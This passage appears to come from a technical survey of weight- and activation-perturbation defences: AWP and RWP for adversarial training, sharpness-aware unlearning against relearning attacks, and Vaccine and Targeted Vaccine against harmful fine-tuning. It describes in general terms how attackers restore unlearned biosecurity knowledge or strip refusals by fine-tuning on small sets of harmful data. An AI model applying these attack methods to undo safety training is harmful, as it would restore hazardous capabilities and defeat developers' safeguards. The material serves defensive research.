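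This works only when the rescaling applies to a whole layer. Suppose a layer has two units whose incoming weights have lengths 3 and 4, which gives the layer a length of 5. Multiplying the first unit's incoming weights by 10 raises the layer's length to about 30. The layer's perturbation limit then grows about sixfold, so the second unit's weights may move about six times as far, although nothing about that unit has changed. Adaptive SAM avoids this by scaling each weight's perturbation to the size of that weight.

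### Gains in robust accuracy

The table shows results for the PreAct ResNet-18 under PGD-20, with and without AWP, averaged over five runs. SVHN is a set of photographed house numbers. The best epoch is the one with the highest robust accuracy on the test images, which slightly inflates the best-epoch results for both methods.

| Dataset | Robust accuracy, best epoch | Robust accuracy, last epoch | Accuracy on unaltered images, best epoch |
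|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 53.4% → 59.1% | 44.5% → 55.9% | 92.2% → 93.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 52.8% → 55.4% | 44.4% → 54.7% | 85.6% → 82.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 27.2% → 30.7% | 20.8% → 30.3% | 56.3% → 54.2% |

AWP nearly eliminated robust overfitting on the two CIFAR datasets, which accounts for the large gains at the last epoch. Keeping the best epoch already avoids most of the overfitting, so AWP then adds only 2.6 points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and lowers accuracy on unaltered images by 3.6 points. Other common remedies, penalties on large weights and two kinds of data augmentation, did worse, with the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 between 51.6% and 52.9%.

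The direction of the perturbation was essential. Random weight perturbations hardly changed robust accuracy up to γ = 0.3, and they had to reach γ = 1 to flatten the loss around the weights as much as AWP did at γ = 0.005. Perturbations that large made the network so hard to train that its robust accuracy fell. Li and colleagues obtained competitive results with random perturbations, but for accuracy on unaltered images.

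PGD can overstate robustness if it fails to find the most damaging change. AutoAttack, a stricter test, combines four attacks and counts an image as correct only if the network withstands all four. Wu and colleagues used it on larger networks, WideResNets trained on CIFAR-10, and added AWP to five existing methods.

| Method | What it adds to adversarial training | AutoAttack accuracy, without → with AWP |
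|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing | 52.6% → 54.0% |
| TRADES | A penalty when predictions differ between the original and altered image | 53.1% → 56.2% |
| MART | More emphasis on misclassified images | 51.1% → 54.2% |
| Pre-training | Earlier training on additional data | 54.9% → 57.4% |
| RST | Unlabelled images with labels guessed by another network | 59.5% → 60.1% |

The gains are smaller than some of those under PGD, but they appear with every method. In 2020 the AWP versions ranked first on the AutoAttack leaderboard, both with and without additional data. Networks have since improved a great deal. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) lists a CIFAR-10 model that reaches 75.3% accuracy under attack, the highest for the same limit, and 93.6% on unaltered images. Bunzel also compared 96 of the 98 robust models on that list with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. The robust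 models are on average 7.6 points less accurate on unaltered images.

All four reviewers criticised the submission for lacking theoretical support. The published version includes a generalisation bound, but like SAM's bound, it doesn't justify perturbing the weights in the worst direction rather than a random one, so the case for AWP is empirical.

### When weight perturbation goes too far

Wu and colleagues found that robust accuracy clearly improved when γ, the limit on the weight perturbation, was between 0.001 and 0.005. At 0.02, the loss was flattest around the trained weights and the gap between training and test robust accuracy was smallest, but both accuracies had fallen.

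To examine this effect, Yu, Han and colleagues (*Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training*, 2022) trained the same kind of network with perturbations from zero to eight times a standard size. Small perturbations raised the best robust accuracy somewhat, and large ones lowered it considerably. They suggest that a network's capacity is limited, so resisting large weight changes leaves less capacity for resisting altered images. On this view, AWP helps mainly by preventing overfitting.

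Yu and colleagues then grouped the altered images by loss and computed the weight perturbation from only some of them. Using low-loss images, which the network already classifies fairly well despite the attack, was enough to eliminate robust overfitting. Using high-loss images did not prevent it and made robust accuracy worse. They conclude that the network is likely to memorise the low-loss images.

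Robust Weight Perturbation (RWP) perturbs the weights in up to ten steps, each meant to increase the loss. Each step uses only images whose loss is at or below a threshold, and the search stops when none remain. The final descent step uses the whole batch. The best threshold for CIFAR-10 was 1.7, which corresponds to a probability of about 18% for the correct class, compared with 10% for a random guess. Early in training, most losses are above the threshold, so the method perturbs the weights little or not at all. RWP would reduce to standard adversarial training with a threshold of zero and to AWP with an infinite one.

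For the PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, RWP reached a best robust accuracy of 58.6% under PGD-20, compared with 55.5% for AWP. On CIFAR-100 the two were nearly equal, at 31.2% and 30.9%. For a larger network on CIFAR-10, RWP led AWP by 62.9% to 58.6% under PGD-20, but Yu and colleagues measured 54.6% and 53.6% under AutoAttack. Most of the apparent advantage therefore came from images on which AutoAttack succeeded and PGD-20 failed. The remaining gain is probably real, since RWP also beat AWP under AutoAttack when combined with TRADES (57.2% to 55.3%) and RST (60.4% to 59.8%).

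### How AWP differs from SAM

| | SAM | AWP |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Loss on the original images | Loss on adversarially altered images |
| Radius | One fixed length ρ for all weights together | γ‖w_l‖ for each layer |
| Purpose | Accuracy on new images | Robust accuracy on new images |

In *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) describe AWP as a combination of SAM and adversarial training. They also tested whether SAM alone, which uses no altered images, makes a network more robust. They attacked CIFAR-10 networks with AutoAttack, allowing only very small changes to the images. Robust accuracy was 31.7% with ordinary training, 51.8% with SAM at ρ = 0.4, 79.5% with adversarial training and 80.1% with AWP. Accuracy on unaltered images was, in the same order, 94.5%, 94.7%, 84.5% and 82.0%. SAM therefore gave some protection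 without lowering accuracy on unaltered images, but far less protection than adversarial training or AWP.

Zhang and colleagues explain this through a single layer that multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W. Changing either W or x alters the product Wx, so a network that tolerates one change may also tolerate the other. This seems to conflict with Yu and colleagues' view that the two kinds of robustness compete. However, Zhang and colleagues started from networks with no protection against altered images, while Yu and colleagues added weight perturbation to networks that already had a good deal of protection.

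In all these experiments the attacker changes the image but not the trained weights, whereas a fine-tuning attacker changes the weights. A defence against fine-tuning therefore has to make the network resist weight changes for their own sake, not just to reduce overfitting, and may need a larger radius than the one that suits AWP. The results of Yu and colleagues suggest that a larger radius could worsen other aspects of the network's performance.

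## Sharpness-aware unlearning against relearning attacks

In 2025 several groups used the worst-case objective to defend against relearning attacks, in which someone fine-tunes a model to restore knowledge that its developer tried to remove.

### Forget loss, retain loss and NPO

Unlearning is further training that aims to remove specific knowledge from a model without retraining it from scratch. It uses a forget set, such as texts on biosecurity, and a retain set of ordinary text that the model should still handle well. The usual objective is

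min over w of L_forget(w) + λ L_retain(w)

The forget loss is low when the model no longer reproduces the forget set. The retain loss is the ordinary training loss on the retain set, and λ sets the balance between the two losses.

The simplest forget loss is the log-probability that the model assigns to the forget texts. It has no lower limit, so training can keep pushing it down long after the texts have become improbable, and damage the rest of the model. Negative preference optimisation (NPO), which Ruiqi Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024, has a floor. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, give a formula for its loss that simplifies, for one text, to

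L_NPO = (2/β) log(1 + r^β)

where r is the text's probability under the current weights divided by its probability under the original model. At the start r is 1, and as r falls towards zero, so does the loss. Its gradient is the gradient of the text's log-probability multiplied by 2r^β/(1 + r^β). This factor starts at 1 and shrinks as the model forgets. With β = 0.05, it is 0.54 once the log-probability has fallen by 20, and about 0.01 once it has fallen by 100, so training hardly pushes on texts that the model has already forgotten.

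A relearning attack fine-tunes the unlearned model on a little data, often a small part of the forget set. If the knowledge returns quickly, unlearning probably hid it without removing it.

### From the attack to the min-max objective

Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, describe the attacker as searching for a weight change ε that minimises a relearning loss at w + ε. They then suppose that this loss is exactly −L_forget. Minimising it is the same as maximising L_forget(w + ε), so with a limit on the length of ε the attack becomes an inner maximisation:

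min over w of [max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L_forget(w + ε)] + λ L_retain(w)

*Sharpness-Aware Parameter Selection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) makes the same connection and uses it to choose which weights to update. Fan and colleagues train on the whole objective. Each update adds the SAM gradient of the forget loss to λ times the retain gradient at the unperturbed weights, so it requires three gradient computations instead of two.

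Real attackers usually minimise the ordinary next-token loss rather than −L_forget, but with NPO the difference is small. On a single text, raising the NPO loss and fine-tuning on the text move the weights in the same direction, because the gradients differ only by the factor above. On a batch, the directions differ somewhat because NPO gives most weight to the texts that the model has forgotten least. They can differ much more if the attacker trains on unrelated data or if the forget loss does not measure the probability of text.

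An exact inner search would protect the forget loss against any weight change within ρ, whatever loss the attacker used, but the attacker may not care about the forget loss. With β = 0.05, a worst-case NPO loss of 10 on one text would keep that text's probability below about a hundred-billionth of its original value, but it would not limit the probability of a correct answer to a question about the same facts. SAM also tries only one direction per step, so an attacker with a different loss may follow a direction that training never tested.

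An attacker can also move the weights outside the radius in a single step. Fan and colleagues used ρ = 0.01 for a model with about seven billion weights, or roughly 0.0000001 per weight. One AdamW step at a learning rate of 0.00001 could move the weights about 80 times that distance. Any protection in their experiments must therefore come from effects of the training that extend well beyond the radius, and the derivation does not show how far they extend.

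### Relearning biosecurity knowledge

The main test used WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, and Zephyr-7B-beta, an open chat model. Fan and colleagues ran unlearning on biosecurity texts for 125 steps and measured effectiveness as one minus accuracy on the biosecurity questions. Random guessing among the four options gives 0.75. They then fine-tuned each model on texts drawn at random from the forget set and averaged the results over five draws. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The table also includes four other ways of smoothing the loss.

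| Method | MMLU accuracy | Before attack | 20 samples | 40 samples | 60 samples | 20 samples, 2 epochs | 20 samples, 3 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| with SAM | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| with random smoothing | 0.41 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| with curvature penalty | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
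| with gradient penalty | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| with weight averaging | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.43 |

SAM lowered MMLU accuracy by two points and did not change how well the unlearning worked before the attack. It helped most against an attacker who repeated the same 20 samples. After three epochs of that attack, accuracy on the biosecurity questions was 63% with plain NPO and 41% with SAM. Training once on 60 different samples, which is the same number of training examples, raised accuracy to 55% despite SAM. Fan and colleagues describe the plain NPO model as nearly back to the original after an attack with 40 or more samples. If the original model's accuracy was about 63%, the 60-sample attack undid more than three-quarters of the unlearning even with SAM.

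SAM also helped when the attacker trained on 60 news articles, maths problems or film-review sentences. The attacker's loss in those runs was not the negative of the forget loss, so the benefit extends beyond the case that the derivation covers. Adversarial prompts, which don't change the weights, made plain NPO much less effective but didn't weaken NPO with SAM. The single-layer argument of Zhang, He and colleagues, which links tolerance of weight changes to tolerance of input changes, would predict this.

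Fan and colleagues varied the radius in another experiment, where a model trained on the Harry Potter books was made to unlearn them. The scores measure how well the model reproduces passages and answers questions about the books, so lower scores after the attack are better. Retained knowledge is the model's score on questions from the retain set.

| Radius ρ | Retained knowledge | Passages after relearning | Questions after relearning |
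|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain NPO) | 34.7 | 67.5 | 45.3 |
| 0.001 | 37.4 | 70.9 | 42.5 |
| 0.01 | 35.5 | 58.4 | 38.3 |
| 0.1 | 23.9 | 53.0 | 40.5 |

A radius of 0.001 was too small to help much. Before the attack, both forgetting scores were zero at every radius, although Fan and colleagues conclude that 0.1 prevents effective forgetting. A radius of 0.1 instead damaged retained knowledge, whose score plain NPO had already cut from 67.0 to 34.7. Even at the best radius, relearning restored more than half of the original score of 99.6 on passages.

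Choi, Yang and Park (2026), in *SAUL*, try to limit the damage to retained knowledge. They apply the worst-case objective to the retain loss as well as the forget loss, and stop forgetting once it has gone far enough. Their measure of forgetting, F, is the ordinary prediction loss on the forget set, so a higher value means more forgetting. The user sets a target α, and a multiplier m controls how strongly training pushes towards it:

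m ← max(0, m + μ(α − F))

where μ sets how fast m reacts. The multiplier grows while F is below α, and shrinks, eventually to zero, once F is above it. Choi and colleagues report better trade-offs between forgetting and general performance than earlier sharpness-based methods achieve. They also warn that robustness to small weight perturbations does not by itself imply resistance to recovery attacks.

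### Other ways of smoothing the forget loss

Random smoothing replaces the worst perturbation with an average over random Gaussian ones, which Fan and colleagues estimated from three draws. The gradient penalty adds a multiple of ‖∇L_forget‖, as SAM does to first order. The curvature penalty adds γ‖∇L_forget(w + μĝ) − ∇L_forget(w)‖, which is γ times the size of the change in the gradient over a short step of length μ in the gradient's direction ĝ. Weight averaging takes the mean of the weights at several points late in training and needs no additional gradients.

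All four methods beat plain NPO under every attack, but their ranking depends on the attack. After one epoch on 20 samples, weight averaging was within 0.01 of SAM and had higher MMLU accuracy. That result alone would favor weight averaging, which also adds almost no computation. After three epochs, however, it had dropped to 0.43, while SAM was at 0.59 and the curvature penalty at 0.52. Random smoothing equalled SAM at 40 samples but, like weight averaging, did badly under repeated training.

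The comparison gives less evidence about why SAM did best. Fan and colleagues tuned the weight of the gradient penalty between 1 and 10, whereas SAM's radius, which plays the same role in the first-order formula, was 0.01. The gap between the two methods may reflect these settings. Some of the benefit of weight averaging could also come from SAM, because they label that method NPO plus averaging but their definition refers to weights from SAM-based training.

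They attribute the gains to lower curvature, arguing that SAM drives the curvature along the gradient towards zero. Minimising L + ρ‖∇L‖ does not require this, because the sum can also stop falling where the slope and the curvature term cancel. Their plots of the loss around the trained weights still support the general idea. With plain NPO, the prediction loss on the forget set formed a narrow peak at the unlearned weights, and all five smoothing methods made the surface flatter. But the plots follow random directions, and the gradient directions that relearning follows can be much sharper.

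### Why RMU gains less

Fan and colleagues also added SAM to two other unlearning methods, GradDiff and RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning). GradDiff uses the log-probability of the forget texts as its forget loss. For each token t of a forget text, RMU penalises ‖h(t) − c·u‖², where h(t) is the model's hidden activation (the numbers that pass from layer to layer), u is a fixed random vector and c is a scale. RMU updates only layers 5, 6 and 7 of the model's 32.

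| Method, without → with SAM | MMLU accuracy | Before attack | 20 samples, 1 epoch | 20 samples, 3 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 0.43 → 0.46 | 0.73 → 0.72 | 0.45 → 0.65 | 0.36 → 0.53 |
| NPO | 0.44 → 0.42 | 0.74 → 0.74 | 0.57 → 0.70 | 0.37 → 0.59 |
| RMU | 0.57 → 0.57 | 0.66 → 0.66 | 0.39 → 0.42 | 0.36 → 0.41 |

RMU preserved much more general knowledge but gained little from SAM. Fan and colleagues attribute this to RMU editing only three layers while the attacker can change them all, which leaves most of the attacker's possible changes outside the perturbations considered in training. When they extended the perturbation from layers 5–7 to layers 1–7, while still updating only layers 5–7, the loss surface became smoother and the model resisted relearning better.

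That experiment supports their account but doesn't rule out others. The figures in the table come from the version that perturbs seven layers, and its gain after three epochs was only 0.05. The forget loss may also matter. GradDiff's is exactly the negative of an ordinary fine-tuning loss and NPO's is close to that, but RMU's measures activations. The perturbation that most increases RMU's loss moves activations away from the random vector, which doesn't necessarily restore the knowledge. RMU also started from weaker unlearning, at 0.66, so the attacker had less to reverse. Testing RMU with all 32 layers open to editing and perturbation would help separate these explanations.

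### Erasing hallucinations from multimodal models

Multimodal models, which take images as well as text, sometimes describe objects that are not in the image. *Beyond Superficial Unlearning* (Fang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) applies unlearning to these object hallucinations. Its method, SARE, builds on EFUF, which scores how well each phrase in a caption matches the image. Low-scoring phrases form the forget set, and high-scoring phrases and whole responses form the retain set. SARE applies the worst-case objective only to the forget loss, with ρ = 0.05. That loss is the negated fine-tuning loss, so the derivation applies exactly to an attacker who fine-tunes on the same phrases.

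Before unlearning, 49.4% of LLaVA-v1.5-7B's captions mentioned at least one absent object. EFUF reduced this share to 41.8% and SARE reduced it to 34.4%. Relearning on 140 samples raised EFUF's figure to 48.9%, but SARE's only to 34.6%. For mPLUG-Owl-7B, the original figure was 69.6%, and relearning raised it from 43.6% to 59.1% with EFUF and from 37.3% to 45.8% with SARE. This second model therefore still recovered a substantial part of its tendency to mention absent objects. LoRA fine-tuning on about 10,000 of the original training samples raised SARE's figures more than relearning did, to 37.9% for LLaVA and 47.2% for mPLUG-Owl.

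Fang and colleagues keep the extra computation small by training only the layers that connect the image encoder to the language model and reusing the encoded images for the second gradient. Each step took 1.07 times as long as with EFUF.

The benefit depends on the choice of ρ, though. On LLaVA, before any relearning, 44.0% of captions mentioned absent objects at ρ = 0.01, 29.1% at 0.05, 29.5% at 0.10 and 50.2% at 0.15. At 0.10 the model was already much worse at answering whether a given object appears in an image, and at 0.15 the unlearning had no benefit. The results also concern a fault that ordinary updates might bring back by accident, so they are weaker evidence about an attacker who wants hazardous knowledge and can keep training until it returns.

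### A longer relearning run

Xiao and colleagues, who propose a rival method, tested SAM against a more persistent attacker. They divided the forget set into two parts with little shared information and unlearned both in Llama-3.1-8B. They then fine-tuned the model on one part, 80% of the data, for 100 epochs and tested it on the other 20%. Because the training data contains little information about the test questions, recovered accuracy mostly reflects knowledge that was still in the weights. They measure accuracy as the average probability the model gives to the correct option, and report the highest smoothed value during the run.

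The table shows this accuracy after relearning. The original model scored 64.0% on the biosecurity questions and 57.6% on the cybersecurity ones, and chance is about 25%. MLP Breaking trains the outputs of certain layers to be at right angles to their original values. CIR (collapse of irrelevant representations) strips each unlearning update of the directions that many texts share.

| Unlearning method | Biosecurity, without → with SAM | Cybersecurity, without → with SAM |
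|---|---|---|
| NPO | 66.7% → 61.9% | 57.1% → 57.7% |
| RMU | 49.8% → 49.0% | 54.6% → 53.5% |
| RMU and CIR | 47.6% → 33.0% | 50.5% → 49.2% |
| MLP Breaking | 58.8% → 48.5% | 55.8% → 47.4% |
| MLP Breaking and CIR | 29.7% → 31.4% | 37.2% → 28.5% |

NPO with SAM, the combination that did best for Fan and colleagues, gave almost no protection. After the attack, the model was two points below its original accuracy on biosecurity and level with it on cybersecurity. This is not a direct replication, since the model, data and attack all differ from theirs. In the cybersecurity runs, NPO alone also raised the loss on ordinary Wikipedia text by 58%, while NPO with SAM raised it by only 10%, and a comparison at equal damage might have favoured SAM. Still, an attacker with most of the forget set and modest computing resources could run this attack on any open-weight model.

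Xiao and colleagues call SAM's benefits limited and inconsistent, but their results fit "inconsistent" better than "limited". SAM lowered recovery by nearly 15 points for RMU with CIR on biosecurity. For MLP Breaking with CIR, it lowered cybersecurity accuracy to 28.5%, below the 31.6% of their own method on the same base, but made the biosecurity result slightly worse. The favourable cybersecurity figure for MLP Breaking with SAM is doubtful, because all five numbers in its row match a row for an unrelated dataset of historical dates. At least one of the two rows is probably a copying error.

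They attribute the fragility to unlearning mainly changing hidden activations along the few directions that account for most of their variation across texts. In a linear approximation, relearning for T steps reverses about 1 − exp(−cσ²T) of the change along a direction, where σ² is the variance along that direction and c is a constant. If cσ² is 1 for a high-variance direction and 0.01 for a low-variance one, three steps reverse 95% of the change along the first and 3% along the second. After 100 steps, the figures are essentially 100% and 63%.

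According to Xiao and colleagues, SAM still changes activations mainly along the common directions. Their own method removes those directions before computing the forget loss, so unlearning has to use the other directions. When added to MLP Breaking and CIR, it held biosecurity accuracy after relearning to 26.4%, compared with 31.4% when SAM was added to the same base.

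## Vaccine and the perturbation of hidden activations

In 2024 Huang and colleagues adapted SAM's two-pass update to protect a model's refusals against harmful fine-tuning. Their method, Vaccine, perturbs hidden activations instead of the weights. It is applied during alignment and needs only harmful prompts paired with safe answers.

### Activation drift

Huang and colleagues took Llama2-7B, a pre-trained model without safety training, and aligned it by ordinary fine-tuning on harmful prompts with safe answers. They then fine-tuned it on SST2, the film-review set, mixed with varying shares of harmful examples. They ran the alignment prompts through the model before and after this second stage and recorded the outputs of its attention layers, which combine information from different tokens. Activation drift is the length of the difference between the two recordings. Both the drift and the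 alignment loss f grew with the share of harmful examples.

Vaccine conjectures that drift in hidden activations breaks alignment, because strongly shifted activations "may no longer encode the right information of the input". Its introduction states more firmly that drift is the cause. If this is right, a model that has learned to answer safely despite shifted activations should also withstand fine-tuning better.

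### Perturbing every layer's output

Let δ_l be a change added to the output of layer l. Vaccine's objective is

min over w of max over ‖(δ₁, …, δ_L)‖ ≤ ρ of f(w; δ₁, …, δ_L)

where the loss f is the alignment loss when the model adds δ_l to the output of each of its L layers. Each layer receives the shifted output of the one before, so an early shift carries through the rest of the network.

For small shifts, the loss rises by about δ₁ᵀg₁ + … + δ_Lᵀg_L, where g_l is the gradient of the loss with respect to layer l's output. As in SAM, this sum is largest when the combined shift points along the combined gradient:

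δ_l = ρ g_l / ‖(g₁, …, g_L)‖

Vaccine divides the gradients of all layers by one shared norm, so the layers to which the loss is most sensitive receive the largest shifts. If two layers have gradients of lengths 3 and 4, and ρ = 2, their shifts have lengths 1.2 and 1.6. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (Akram, Yenugu and colleagues, 2026) combines Vaccine with a defence called Booster and normalises each layer separately, which would give both shifts a length of 2.

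Like SAM, Vaccine runs each batch through the model twice per update. The first pass gives the gradient with respect to each layer's output, which determines δ_l. The second pass adds δ_l to each layer's output and gives the gradient that updates the weights.

In practice, each example gets its own shifts because the solution depends on that example's gradients, although the objective as written has one set of shifts for all examples. Latent adversarial training, from the same year, has the same objective but takes several ascent steps and is meant to repair a model after an attack.

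Huang and colleagues train with LoRA to save memory. The alignment stage trains a rank-8 adapter on the attention layers and merges it into the model. The user's fine-tuning then trains a second adapter. Using a single adapter for both stages raised Vaccine's harmful score on SST2 from 48.9 to 55.2. Vaccine's second pass in each alignment step nearly doubles the time per step for Llama2-7B, from 0.37 to 0.73 seconds, but hardly changes memory use.

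### Which weight changes the shifts cover

Fine-tuning changes weights, so Vaccine can help only to the extent that its activation shifts resemble those caused by weight changes. Suppose fine-tuning adds E to a layer's matrix W. For an input x, the output moves from Wx to Wx + Ex, a shift of length at most ‖E‖‖x‖. If x has length 50, a radius of 2 covers every E with norm up to 0.04, as well as any larger E that shifts the output for x by no more than 2.

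For a single input x to a single layer with weights W, Vaccine and SAM are equivalent. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, the gradient with respect to W is gxᵀ, so a SAM perturbation of length r is E = r gxᵀ/(‖g‖‖x‖). This shifts the output by r‖x‖ in the direction of g, which is Vaccine's shift with ρ = r‖x‖.

With several inputs the two methods differ, because the same E applies to every input. For example, a layer might have a single output and two similar inputs, (1, 0) and (1, 0.1). Raising the output by 1 for both inputs requires a weight change of (1, 0), which has length 1. Raising it by 1 for the first input and lowering it by 1 for the second requires (1, −20), which is about 20 times as long. Vaccine treats the two cases as equally likely threats because it measures only the activations. Some of its training therefore goes into resisting combinations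 of shifts that only a very large weight change could produce.

Vaccine can also miss weight changes that matter. The change (0, 5) moves the outputs for those two inputs by 0 and 0.5, but it moves the output for the input (0, 1) by 5. If the alignment data contain only inputs like the first two, training against small shifts gives no assurance about a harmful prompt like the third. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, make this argument about defences that hold activations steady on reference prompts during fine-tuning. They also argue that holding the weights steady is insufficient because activations can still shift. That is true of a single layer, but if no weight in the model changes, its activations on a given prompt cannot change either.

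An exact inner search would thus cover any weight change that shifts activations on the alignment prompts by at most ρ in total, but not larger shifts or shifts on other prompts. Weight changes outside the attention layers can also shift activations at points where Vaccine adds no perturbation.

### Results on poisoned user data

Huang and colleagues aligned Llama2-7B, Vicuna-7B and OPT-2.7B, each on 2,000 safe examples from BeaverTails, a public collection of harmful prompts with safe and unsafe answers. They then fine-tuned each model on user data, usually 1,000 examples, in which a chosen share were unsafe BeaverTails answers, and computed the harmful score on 500 unseen prompts. The table compares ordinary alignment with Vaccine for Llama2-7B on SST2.

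| Harmful share of user data | Harmful score, ordinary → Vaccine | Task accuracy, ordinary → Vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 48.6 → 42.4 | 94.2% → 92.6% |
| 1% | 49.8 → 42.2 | 94.4% → 92.6% |
| 5% | 52.6 → 42.8 | 94.8% → 93.0% |
| 10% | 55.2 → 48.2 | 94.4% → 93.8% |
| 20% | 60.0 → 56.6 | 94.2% → 95.0% |

Vaccine lowered the harmful score by up to 9.8 points and accuracy by up to 1.8, both at a harmful share of 5%. At the same share, it lowered the harmful score by 11.0 points on news classification and 13.8 on open-ended instructions. On maths problems, where fine-tuning ran for longer, it lowered the score by only 3.4 points, to 65.0. On SST2, it lowered the score by 5.6 points for OPT-2.7B and 6.4 for Vicuna-7B.

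These gains are modest, and the model aligned with Vaccine already had a harmful score of 43.8 before any user fine-tuning. Vaccine's 6.2-point advantage with clean user data cannot come from resisting harmful examples, since there were none. As the share of harmful examples rose from 0% to 20%, its score increased by 14.2 points, compared with 11.4 for ordinary alignment.

Chance may also account for part of the difference. The team reports no error bars, and one of its experiments suggests that scores vary a good deal between runs. To save time, the team tried perturbing the activations only at every τ-th step. With τ = 10,000, the harmful score was 53.2, compared with 50.4 for full Vaccine and 59.2 for ordinary alignment. If this test used the standard 50 epochs in batches of five, training took 20,000 steps, with a perturbation at only about two of them. Two steps seem unlikely to provide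 two-thirds of the benefit.

The radius had a clearer effect. Raising ρ from 0.01 to 10 lowered the harmful score from 54.4 to 44.2 and accuracy from 94.4% to 89.0%. At ρ = 1, the alignment loss after fine-tuning was 0.0075, down from 0.0437 at ρ = 0.01, but the harmful score was still 54.4. The model still gave safe answers to the alignment prompts but was no safer on new ones. Random shifts did much worse than gradient-based ones. They lowered the harmful score to 53.6 only when they were large enough to reduce accuracy to 69.6%, whereas Vaccine reached 49.0 with 93.6% accuracy at ρ = 2.

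### Testing the drift explanation

The evidence that drift causes the loss of safety is correlational. Fine-tuning that changes a model's answers will nearly always change its activations too, so drift could accompany the damage even if most of the drift were harmless. A stronger test would be to limit drift during harmful fine-tuning and check whether the model stays safe, or to restore the original activations afterwards and check whether refusals return.

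Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Anchor*, trained a model on harmful examples while strictly limiting how far its activations could drift. Between steps 120 and 480, the drift stayed at about 35 while the harmful score rose from 12 to 59. Training on harmless data caused more drift. Total drift is therefore a poor guide to safety, though drift in a few particular directions could still be responsible for the rise in harmful score.

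Evidence from restoring the original activations further supports the drift explanation. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six models on up to 100 harmful examples. They then ran each damaged model alongside the original and replaced its activations at one layer with the original's, for every token. When that layer was deep enough, refusals returned even though the layers above it kept their altered weights. The changed activations therefore contributed to the failure.

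But the damaged models still had the information about the prompt. A linear classifier that Lee and colleagues trained on the original model's activations still ranked most harmful prompts above harmless ones in the damaged models. Its scores had shifted together, so its original cut-off was at most 60% accurate in 49 of 72 tests. Such drift could leave the information intact but prevent later layers from using it. The classifier is weak evidence about refusal, since it worked almost as well on models that had never had safety training.

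For benign fine-tuning, *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) attributes the change in refusal behavior mainly to the final layer, where a signal to comply outweighs a refusal signal that is still present. If so, an explanation based on drift would need to specify which activations move and in which direction. Activations may move away from the directions associated with refusal, or those directions may themselves change. *RefusalGuard* (2026) separates these two possibilities, which a single measure of drift combines. A useful experiment would compare a Vaccine-trained model with an ordinarily aligned one at equal drift. If Vaccine works by reducing drift, the two models should be equally harmful.

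### Targeted Vaccine

*Targeted Vaccine* (Liu, Lin et al., 2024), a follow-up that Huang co-wrote, found that perturbing fewer layers worked better. With 10% harmful data, the harmful score of Llama2-7B was 23.8 when Vaccine perturbed all 32 layers and 14.6 when it perturbed only the first 20. Because the perturbed layers share a single norm limit, omitting 12 layers also increases the shifts in the other 20, which may explain some of the improvement.

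Their method chooses layers by how strongly they affect the harmful loss h. Every 200 steps it computes the gradient of h with respect to each layer's activations on a batch of harmful examples. If s_l is the length of that gradient, layer l has the sampling probability

p_l = s_l / (s₁ + … + s_L)

At each step the method samples eight layers, perturbs and trains them, and freezes the rest. Unlike Vaccine, it needs some harmful answers, but 200 examples were enough. Freezing layers reduced peak memory from 34.25 to 23.45 GB, so training fits on a consumer graphics card with 24 GB.

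The table gives harmful scores for Llama2-7B after fine-tuning on SST2.

| Harmful share of user data | Ordinary alignment | Vaccine | Targeted Vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 5% | 14.4 | 9.2 | 4.4 |
| 10% | 30.9 | 23.8 | 15.0 |
| 20% | 71.9 | 45.7 | 30.3 |
| 40% | 79.2 | 59.9 | 48.3 |

Average task accuracy was 94.4% with ordinary alignment, 91.6% with Vaccine and 92.0% with Targeted Vaccine. All three models started out far safer than those in the original experiments, probably because Liu and colleagues used an improved version of the BeaverTails alignment data. With 5% harmful user data, ordinary alignment had a harmful score of 14.4, compared with 42.8 for Vaccine in the original experiments. Better alignment data may therefore matter more than perturbing activations. The safer starting point also gives a fairer test of Vaccine, which lowered the harmful score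 by 26 points when 20% of the user data was harmful.

Targeted Vaccine had lower harmful scores than Vaccine at every harmful share, and on news classification (9.6 against 27.5) and maths problems (18.0 against 34.3). The size of the advantage is uncertain, because the harmful score moved between 10.6 and 19.8 without any trend when the team varied ρ from 1 to 6. That range is as wide as the gap between the two methods at a harmful share of 10%. The two methods differed by less than one point on Vicuna-7B and Qwen2-7B.

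The value of choosing layers by gradient is also unproven, since perturbing the first 20 layers gave 14.6 and the full method gave 15.0. Both approaches give little protection to the last layers, and an attacker may be able to exploit that. When Lee and colleagues froze layers 0 to 17 of Llama-3.1-8B and repeated the attack with 100 harmful examples, the refusal rate still fell from at least 92% to at most 1%. To bring refusals back, they had to restore the activations at layer 27 or 28, whereas restoring them at layer 15 had been enough before the layers were frozen.

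## Simulating the attacker's update in Booster and TAR

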